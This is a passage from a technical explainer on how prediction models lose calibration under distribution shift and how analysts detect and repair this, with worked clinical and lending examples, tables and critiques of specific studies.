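Methods that fill in missing values usually assume that untested patients resemble tested patients with the same recorded data. In a delta adjustment, the analyst shifts the filled-in values by δ, recalculates the predictions, and notes where decisions change. With multiple imputation, the analyst shifts every draw before averaging the predictions. This δ describes the missing values, whereas the δ in the testing simulation describes how often doctors order a test.

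For a yes/no input, δ shifts the log-odds of the missing value. In the blood marker example, half of the tested patients have the marker, and the risk is 45% with it and 5% without it.

| δ | Untested patients with the marker | Risk of untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 16% |
| −0.51 | 37.5% | 20% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| +0.51 | 62.5% | 30% |
| +1 | 73% | 34% |

A clinic that treats patients at probabilities above 20% would therefore be right to treat untested patients if at least 37.5% of them have the marker.

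For a numerical input, the analyst adds δ to the filled-in value. Suppose a logistic model gives a patient a score of 12% after the analyst fills in a missing laboratory result, and each extra unit of that result adds 0.3 to the log-odds. Reaching 20% requires another 0.61 in log-odds, so the decision changes if the filled-in value is about 2 units too low. If results typically vary by 4 units between patients, an error of that size is plausible.

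The recorded inputs do not determine δ, but outcomes can narrow its range. If 25% of untested patients have the disease, and the marker carries the same risk in them as in tested patients, δ must be close to 0. At a new hospital without outcomes, staff could test a random sample of patients who would normally go untested. With a hundred such tests, they could estimate the share with the marker to within about 10 percentage points.

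### Several shifts at once

Shifts that are harmless alone can reverse a decision together. Under label shift, a change in the base rate and an error in a filled-in value affect different factors in Bayes' rule, so their effects on the log-odds add up. A decision not to treat becomes wrong when

ln(new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds) + effect of the value error > logit(threshold) − logit(score).

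For the patient with a score of 12%, the right-hand side is 0.61.

| New base rate | Value error needed to reach 20%, in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 |
| 12% | 0.40 |
| 14% | 0.22 |
| 16% | 0.07 |

If the base rate rises to 14%, this patient's risk rises to about 17%. A value error of 0.3 alone raises it to about 16%, and the two together raise it to 21%.

The effects of other shifts do not always add up. A change in the patient mix also changes the base rate, so applying a base-rate correction on top would count part of the effect twice. It is safer to state which processes change and which stay fixed, then recalculate for the whole population. Thams and colleagues do this by changing several conditional probabilities at once, such as the age distribution and the rate of testing at each age. They limit the combined size of the shifts, which excludes the unlikely case where all of them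 reach their maximum at once.

### From probabilities to decisions

A tipping point doesn't show how much harm follows once the population passes it. The analyst can measure that harm by counting wrong decisions and calculating the loss in net benefit (true positives minus false positives weighted by the threshold odds).

Suppose 1,000 patients have a base rate of 10%, and 620 of them have a score of 5%, 250 have 12% and 130 have 30%. The clinic treats patients who score above 20% and does not correct its scores. The table compares the clinic's decisions with the best decisions under label shift.

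| New base rate | True risk at a score of 12% | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Net benefit lost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 116 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 14% | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| 17% | 20.1% | 254 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 23% | 256 | 11 |
| 30% | 34% | 261 | 47 |

Just past the tipping point, a quarter of all decisions are wrong, but these errors do almost no harm, because treating and not treating are nearly equally good for a patient whose risk is close to the threshold. As the base rate rises further, to 30%, the number of wrong decisions barely changes, but the harm grows more than a hundredfold. Counting wrong decisions would therefore exaggerate the harm from small shifts and understate the harm from large ones.

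A different kind of tipping point ignores these costs. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) defines the base rate below which the share of correct positives starts to fall steeply, which is

√(false positive rate) / (√(true positive rate) + √(false positive rate)).

The formula gives 34% for the clinic's rule. But treating patients with a score of 30% is worthwhile at any base rate above 6.1%, because the clinic accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. The formula describes only the shape of a curve, so it cannot replace a threshold based on benefit and harm.

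### Whether worst cases are too pessimistic

Critics of worst-case analysis object that the worst case may never happen, and Thams and colleagues say this of a version of the subpopulation method that allows shifts in who gets tested. In their simulation, 27% of healthy patients have a test and 27% of ill patients do not. If the method considers subpopulations smaller than 27%, the worst one contains only tested healthy patients and untested ill ones, a pattern of testing that no hospital would follow.

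Robustness sets and directional stability values restrict the kind of shift considered. In the job-training data, this helps an analyst see which characteristics matter to the result, rather than only that some shift could reverse it.

Analysts sometimes use a model's probabilities in place of a group membership that nobody recorded, to estimate how much the group's outcomes differ from others'. The bound on the error in this estimate grows in proportion to the largest miscalibration allowed, but two simulations suggest that how close the actual error comes to the bound depends on the setting. In *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026), a miscalibration of 5 percentage points in the most harmful pattern produced an error of 0.434, against a bound of 0.439 and a true effect of 1. A symmetric pattern produced almost no error. In *When to Trust Confidence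 Thresholding* (2026), the most harmful pattern produced an error only 32–42% as large as the bound. The limit on miscalibration is therefore not enough to predict the error, and analysts should also test patterns of miscalibration that seem likely.

The other common objection is that the limits are arbitrary. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest, based on their experience, treating stability values above 0.6 as a warning, but they say the cutoff should depend on the shifts an analyst expects. The clinic's directional value of 0.88 would trigger the warning. But if the high-risk share has never fallen below 44% in past years, the largest shift on record has a value of 0.99, and the decision could bear a much larger shift. An analyst who reports the tipping point doesn't need to choose a limit in advance, and readers can compare the tipping point with any history or medical knowledge they have.

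Both objections assume that the analysis includes the change that occurs. If it doesn't, the result can be far too optimistic, which Thams and colleagues call a risk of false confidence. A base-rate sweep for the kidney-disease models that Eniolade moved from India to Boston would have missed nearly all the problem, because correcting for Boston's lower base rate reduces a prediction of 99.9% only to 99.5%.

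## Recalibration and monitoring after a shift

The right way to repair a miscalibrated model depends on what has changed, and the wrong repair can make some predictions worse. In the clinic with two equally large groups of patients, a new treatment cut the high-risk group's risk from 50% to 20% and left the low-risk group's at 10%. The model still predicts 50% and 10%, an average of 30%, but only 15% of patients now have the event. If an analyst lowers every patient's log-odds by the same amount until the average is right, the predictions become 26% and 4%. The prediction for low-risk patients, which was correct before the repair, is now less than half their true risk.

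### Matching the repair to the failure

| What has changed | Repair | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | Intercept update | Some new outcomes |
| Predictions have also become too extreme or too mild | New intercept and slope | More new outcomes |
| Only the base rate, and no outcomes have arrived | Estimated base rate and prior-odds correction | New inputs |
| Only the mix of inputs | Importance weighting | New inputs, and old labelled cases of every kind |
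| How the inputs relate to the outcome | Retraining | Many new outcomes |

An intercept update adds the same number, a, to the log-odds of every prediction, where a is chosen so that the predicted probabilities add up to the observed number of events. Because only one number is estimated, the update works with fairly little data. But if the true value of a is closer to zero than the standard error of its estimate (about 0.11 with 100 events among 1,000 patients), updating will on average make the model worse.

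This probably explains a result in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*. In simulations with a constant event rate, models left unchanged had a better intercept and slope than models that the researchers kept updating. When the event rate rose or fell, the slope of the unchanged models stayed within 0.02 of 1, but their intercept moved steadily away from 0, which an intercept update can correct.

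If the slope is wrong too, the analyst can fit the intercept and slope together with Platt scaling. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that this generally worked better than changing the intercept alone for a model in use at a group of New York hospitals. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a test to help analysts choose between these updates, which accounts for the amount of new data and guards against overfitting.

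Fitting a temperature on labelled cases from several hospitals makes it less dependent on any one of them, but a single temperature can't be right for hospitals that need different corrections. In the earlier X-ray example, the model's calibration slopes were 1, 0.75 and 0.25 at hospitals A, B and C, so the right temperatures are 1, 1.33 and 4. A compromise of 1.5 changes the slopes to 1.5, 1.13 and 0.38. The predictions at hospital A, which were calibrated, become too mild, while those at hospital C are still far too extreme. The spread of the three temperatures indicates how wrong a single temperature could be at a fourth hospital.

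Retraining can repair changed weights, but the new model may still be out of date. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years of training data, the model will be calibrated to the middle of that period, not the end. As a remedy, they describe training the model on all the data and then recalibrating the overall level of its predictions on recent cases.

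### Estimating the new base rate without outcomes

Under label shift, the share of cases that a model flags reveals the new base rate. The true and false positive rates stay the same, so

new base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. If it flags 24% of new patients, their base rate is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. The analyst can then apply the prior-odds correction.

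The estimate is noisy if the model discriminates poorly. With a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%, the formula multiplies any error in the flagged share by ten. The estimate also fails under other kinds of shift. When covariate shift raised the clinic's base rate to 42%, a rule that flags the high-risk group would have given an estimate of 93%.

### How large weights ruin importance weighting

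Under covariate shift, old labelled cases are still correct examples, but they occur in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting fits the recalibration function q to those cases by minimising

Σ w(xᵢ) × loss(q(pᵢ), yᵢ), where w is the density ratio between the new and old populations.

To estimate the weights, the analyst can train a second classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones. If the classifier estimates a probability d that a case is new, the case's weight is d / (1 − d) times the ratio of old cases to new ones.

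Unequal weights mean that a few cases dominate the result. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

With the clinic's weights of 0.4 and 1.6, 1,000 old cases are equivalent to about 735 equally weighted ones. But if the high-risk group had grown from 1% of patients to half, each of its ten old cases would have a weight of 50, and the 1,000 cases would be equivalent to about 40.

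Small changes in many inputs have the same effect. In the table, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the average of each moves by half a standard deviation.

| Inputs that shift | Effective sample size of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 779 |
| 5 | 287 |
| 10 | 82 |
| 20 | 7 |

Analysts often cap the largest weights, which reduces the noise, but the weighted cases then no longer match the new population, so some of the original miscalibration remains. Weighting only on the model's score and a few important inputs can also help, as long as the risk doesn't depend on other inputs that have shifted.

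### Nine years of loans

Recalibration and retraining had different benefits in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026), a study of defaults among 1.35 million American loans. The study started with a model trained on loans issued before 2010 and compared three policies for predicting defaults in each year from 2010 to 2018. The first left the model unchanged, the second recalibrated it every year with isotonic regression on the previous year's loans, and the third trained a new model every year on the previous three years of loans.

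| Policy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Average yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.608 | 3.5% | 0.147 | 0.032 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 2.6% | 0.145 | 0.042 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 2.5% | 0.140 | 0.031 |

Recalibration improved ECE nearly as much as retraining did. It could not improve the AUROC, because isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases. These results give a lender little reason to pay for yearly retraining if it needs only accurate probabilities at each score, but retraining is clearly better for separating good borrowers from bad ones.

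The last column sums the absolute year-to-year changes in AUROC and ECE. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that yearly recalibration was less steady because isotonic regression is flexible enough to fit noise in a single year's data. The correction's one-year lag could also make it less steady whenever the default rate changes direction.

They recommend their own policy, which intervenes only when the inputs have shifted enough and uses the model's recent performance to help decide whether to recalibrate or retrain. It had the lowest average yearly change, at 0.029, but its ECE of 3.2% was worse than plain yearly recalibration's. They also chose its settings from 23 distinct options using the same nine years on which they report its results.

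The evidence that this policy is steadier has another weakness. The researchers calculated intervals by resampling the years at random, which scrambles their order and tends to exaggerate the changes between them. The unchanged model's actual value of 0.032 is below its own 95% interval of 0.033 to 0.078. The policy's stated cost is also unclear. The paper gives 12 units, but one retraining at 5 units and two recalibrations at 1 unit each add up to 7. The extra 5 units would match the initial training, which the unchanged model also needed but which the paper left out of that model's cost.

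### Answering fewer cases

A system can also respond to a shift by leaving more cases to people. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that answer only when a confidence score is above a threshold. They set the threshold using labelled cases. The system answers nothing unless those cases give good statistical evidence that its answers meet a target accuracy, which is 90% by default.

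They simulated shifts in CLINC, a set of requests that a program must sort by what the user wants. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the program's categories. When these made up 30% of requests, only 75.3% of the answers given with the old threshold were correct. The table shows the results after each repair.

| Simulated shift | Repair | Answers that were correct | Requests answered |
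|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Weights from the known base rates | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% conditional shift | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% conditional shift | New labels | No answers | 0% |

Reweighting corrected for the base-rate shift, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. This correction also used the exact base rates, which an operator would rarely know. With estimated weights, the system answered more requests but missed the 90% target.

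To create the conditional shift, the researchers turned a share of the confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests, so weighting by the inputs could not correct for it. New labels restored the target at a shift of 5%. At 10%, at most about 90% of the confident answers could be correct, so no threshold could pass a test that requires clear evidence that at least 90% are correct.

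The researchers also tested a monitor that obtained labels for 5% of requests. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a conditional shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time, so many wrong answers would have reached users before any alarm. The study measured the accuracy of the answers given, not calibration, but monitoring calibration also requires waiting for labels.

### Monitoring with outcomes

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, built a monitor that updates its view of a model's calibration as outcomes arrive. It works as follows:

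1. Start with a logistic calibration curve, which converts the model's predictions into observed risks.
2. After each new outcome, move the curve's coefficients a small step in the direction that would have reduced the error for that case.
3. Record the gap between the model's prediction and the current curve.
4. Keep a window of recent gaps and compare its older and newer parts. If the newer gaps are larger by more than chance would explain, raise an alarm and discard the older part.
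5. Use the remaining cases to update the model.

The window's length adapts to the data, unlike the fixed rolling windows common in weather forecasting. In simulations, Davis and colleagues found that most of the cases left in the window after an alarm dated from after the drift began, which makes them suitable for recalibration. The method assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct and represent the patients for whom the model makes predictions.

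In the VA's surgical models, this monitor led to two recalibrations for death, six for readmission and four for pneumonia over ten years. A yearly schedule would have required about ten for each. But the monitor checked only the population as a whole, and *Emerging algorithmic bias* reports that updates sometimes reduced and sometimes increased differences in performance between patient groups. Only 9% of the operations were on women, so the overall calibration curve could hide large errors in predictions for women.

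A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes needs time to collect evidence. Suppose a model with an AUROC of 0.75 starts to overestimate a 10% risk by about a quarter. A standard test of the calibration intercept needs about 1,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A hospital with 200 such patients a month would wait more than seven months, plus the time each outcome takes to occur.

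Larger changes justify faster updates. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients in New York. The models checked their calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moved this window forward by 500 patients at a time, and updated if the error passed a threshold. The updated models always outperformed the original ones. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked better than the other strategies it tested. These results are consistent with the simulation in which updating did harm, because the event rate in that simulation was constant.

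Some models update after every new case and gradually forget old data. Jenkins and colleagues note that each version of such a model can be tested on only the next case, and that two patients with identical characteristics may receive different risk estimates on different days.

### Monitoring without outcomes

A hospital can notice some changes before it knows patients' outcomes. Early in the pandemic, one sepsis model produced 43% more alerts than before, and the hospital temporarily switched it off. But a hospital can't tell from the number of alerts whether its patients are sicker or the model is wrong. To estimate calibration without new outcomes, the analyst has to assume which kind of shift has occurred.

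Popordanoska and colleagues assume label shift. For each band of scores, their method estimates the new event frequency as

If the base rate changes but cases with the event are still spread across the score bands in the same proportions, the event rate in a band after the shift is (new base rate / old base rate) × (share of all old cases that were in the band and had the event) / (share of all new cases that are in the band).

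Suppose 10% of old cases had scores near 20%, and a fifth of those had the event. Then 2% of all old cases were in this band and had the event. If the base rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the estimate for that share doubles to 4%. If the band now contains 11.1% of all cases, the estimated event frequency within it is 4% / 11.1% = 36%, so the model's prediction of 20% would be 16 points too low. Repeating this for every band gives an estimate of the calibration error.

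The researchers tested this on images and text with known labels. For a model that predicts the star ratings of Amazon reviews, the calibration error rose from 0.92 to 2.27 on the paper's scale, and the method's estimate was 2.02. For a model that identifies animals in photographs, the error rose from 0.75 to 1.08, and the estimate was 1.38. Most estimates for the standard image datasets were closer. But the researchers created the shifts by resampling cases within each class, which guaranteed that the label-shift assumption held. They also found that the weights became unreliable when an ImageNet class had fewer than 20 labelled cases in the old data.

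An analyst who assumes covariate shift can instead calculate the calibration error on the old labelled cases, counting each in proportion to its importance weight. Large weights make this estimate as unreliable as they make recalibration.

The two assumptions can lead to very different conclusions from the same data. Suppose the clinic's high-risk group has grown to 80% of patients, and the model predicts 10% for one group and 50% for the other. The estimated ECE is 0 if we assume covariate shift and 0.51 if we assume label shift. If the new treatment is also in use, the true ECE is 0.24, and neither method can recover it. Running both is still worthwhile, because a large difference between the estimates shows that the result depends on the assumption.

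### Late and selectively recorded outcomes

Outcomes that arrive late can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients every 30 days, and 10% of them die within 30 days of admission, with the deaths spread evenly over that time. The hospital learns of each death immediately but can count a patient as a survivor only after 30 days. After 60 days, it knows of about 100 deaths and 900 survivors among the first 1,000 patients, and about 50 deaths among the second 1,000. Deaths therefore make up about 14% of the known outcomes, while a calibrated model predicts an average risk of 10%.

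| How the analyst treats unfinished cases | Apparent death rate |
|---|---|
| Leaves out patients whose outcome is still unknown | 150 / 1,050 = 14.3% |
| Counts them as survivors | 150 / 2,000 = 7.5% |
| Uses only patients admitted at least 30 days ago | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |

Only the last row gives the right rate, but it excludes the most recent patients. Kopanitsa argues that partial labels, delayed outcomes and substitute events can still support regular calibration checks. That is reasonable if the analyst accounts for the delay, but the first two rows show how easily an early check can mislead.

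The lending study underestimates this problem because it recalibrated each year's model on the previous year's loans, as if a lender knew by January whether a December loan would default. A real lender would have to wait or use older loans, so the gains from both recalibration and retraining would probably be smaller.

Some outcomes are never observed. For example, the lending data contain only loans that lenders granted, so nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have defaulted. As with the lactate tests in intensive care, rejected applicants could have a different risk from approved applicants with identical inputs if lenders also used information that the model doesn't receive.

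Selective testing causes the same problem in medicine. Suppose 1,000 patients correctly receive a predicted risk of 10%, so 100 have the disease. Doctors order a confirmatory test for 60 of those 100 and for 180 of the other 900. Among the 240 tested patients, 60 have the disease, or 25%, so the model seems to greatly underestimate the risk. If the hospital counts untested patients as healthy, the rate is 6%, and the model seems to overestimate it. To estimate the true rate, the hospital could test a random sample of the patients whom doctors would not have tested and weight each of their results by the inverse of the sampling rate.

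### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can become inaccurate because people act on it. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk for a group of patients, and the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The treatment halves their risk, so only 20% have the event. During monitoring, the model would appear to overestimate their risk, and recalibration would lower the prediction to 20%. The hospital would then stop treating these patients, their risk would return to 40%, and the next recalibration would raise the prediction again. Each update would fit the latest outcomes, but the patients would go without an effective treatment half the time.

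*Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a study plan for updating a model already in use, gives feedback from the model's use as one reason to expect its performance to fall. Using the model changes how its inputs relate to outcomes and which patients appear in the data. The plan describes this as a general risk and doesn't measure it.

To avoid the cycle, the hospital has to decide which risk the model should predict. Doctors who use the model to choose whom to treat need the risk without treatment. An analyst can estimate this from treatment records, as in the study of statins and QRISK3, if the records include the reasons for treating. A more direct approach is to hide the prediction from staff for a small random group of patients, whose outcomes then show the risk under ordinary care. This is ethical only when it is uncertain whether the predictions help.

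### Whether to look for the cause first

In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts should investigate why a model is miscalibrated before they adjust it. They imagine a model for cancer recurrence that was built at hospital A and is miscalibrated at hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists examine tumours differently. Hospital B recalibrates it. If hospital B's way of examining tumours is unusual, the original model is still the better choice for most other hospitals. If hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's way of examining tumours, the recalibrated model will soon be miscalibrated even at hospital B.

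A prostate cancer model underestimated risk in later groups of patients. One likely reason is that doctors had switched from taking six tissue samples to twelve. Another is that the model came from a study that recorded family history for everyone, while ordinary clinics may note it only when a relative's cancer was serious. A clinic can use these possible explanations to judge whether the model will suit its own patients, but an intercept fitted at another hospital would not help it decide.

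Swaminathan and colleagues also object to repeating the intercept adjustment at every site. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds. If a unit had 20 events among 200 patients, the 95% interval for its intercept would extend about 0.5 either side of the estimate, so the update could easily add more error than it removes. Adjusting the intercept for an ethnic group in effect adds race to the model without explaining why it matters.

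Patients receive wrong risks for as long as a shift is being investigated, which is a reason to update the model's intercept quickly. The update needs little data, keeps what the model has already learned, and works well when only the event rate has changed. Earlier methodological work that Swaminathan and colleagues criticise recommended such small updates over re-estimating every weight. But two dementia models still gave risks that were too low for low-risk people and too high for high-risk people after researchers refitted the intercept, probably because the relationship between the inputs and dementia changes with age.

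Swaminathan and colleagues don't oppose recalibration, and they accept that even a partial explanation can be useful. An intercept update is a sensible temporary repair if the slope is close to 1, the error is similar across patient groups, and the hospital hasn't changed how it records outcomes. But the cancer model could pass all these checks even if hospital B's pathologists were about to change their method. Nothing in the hospital's data would show the coming change, so the analyst would have to ask the pathologists about it.
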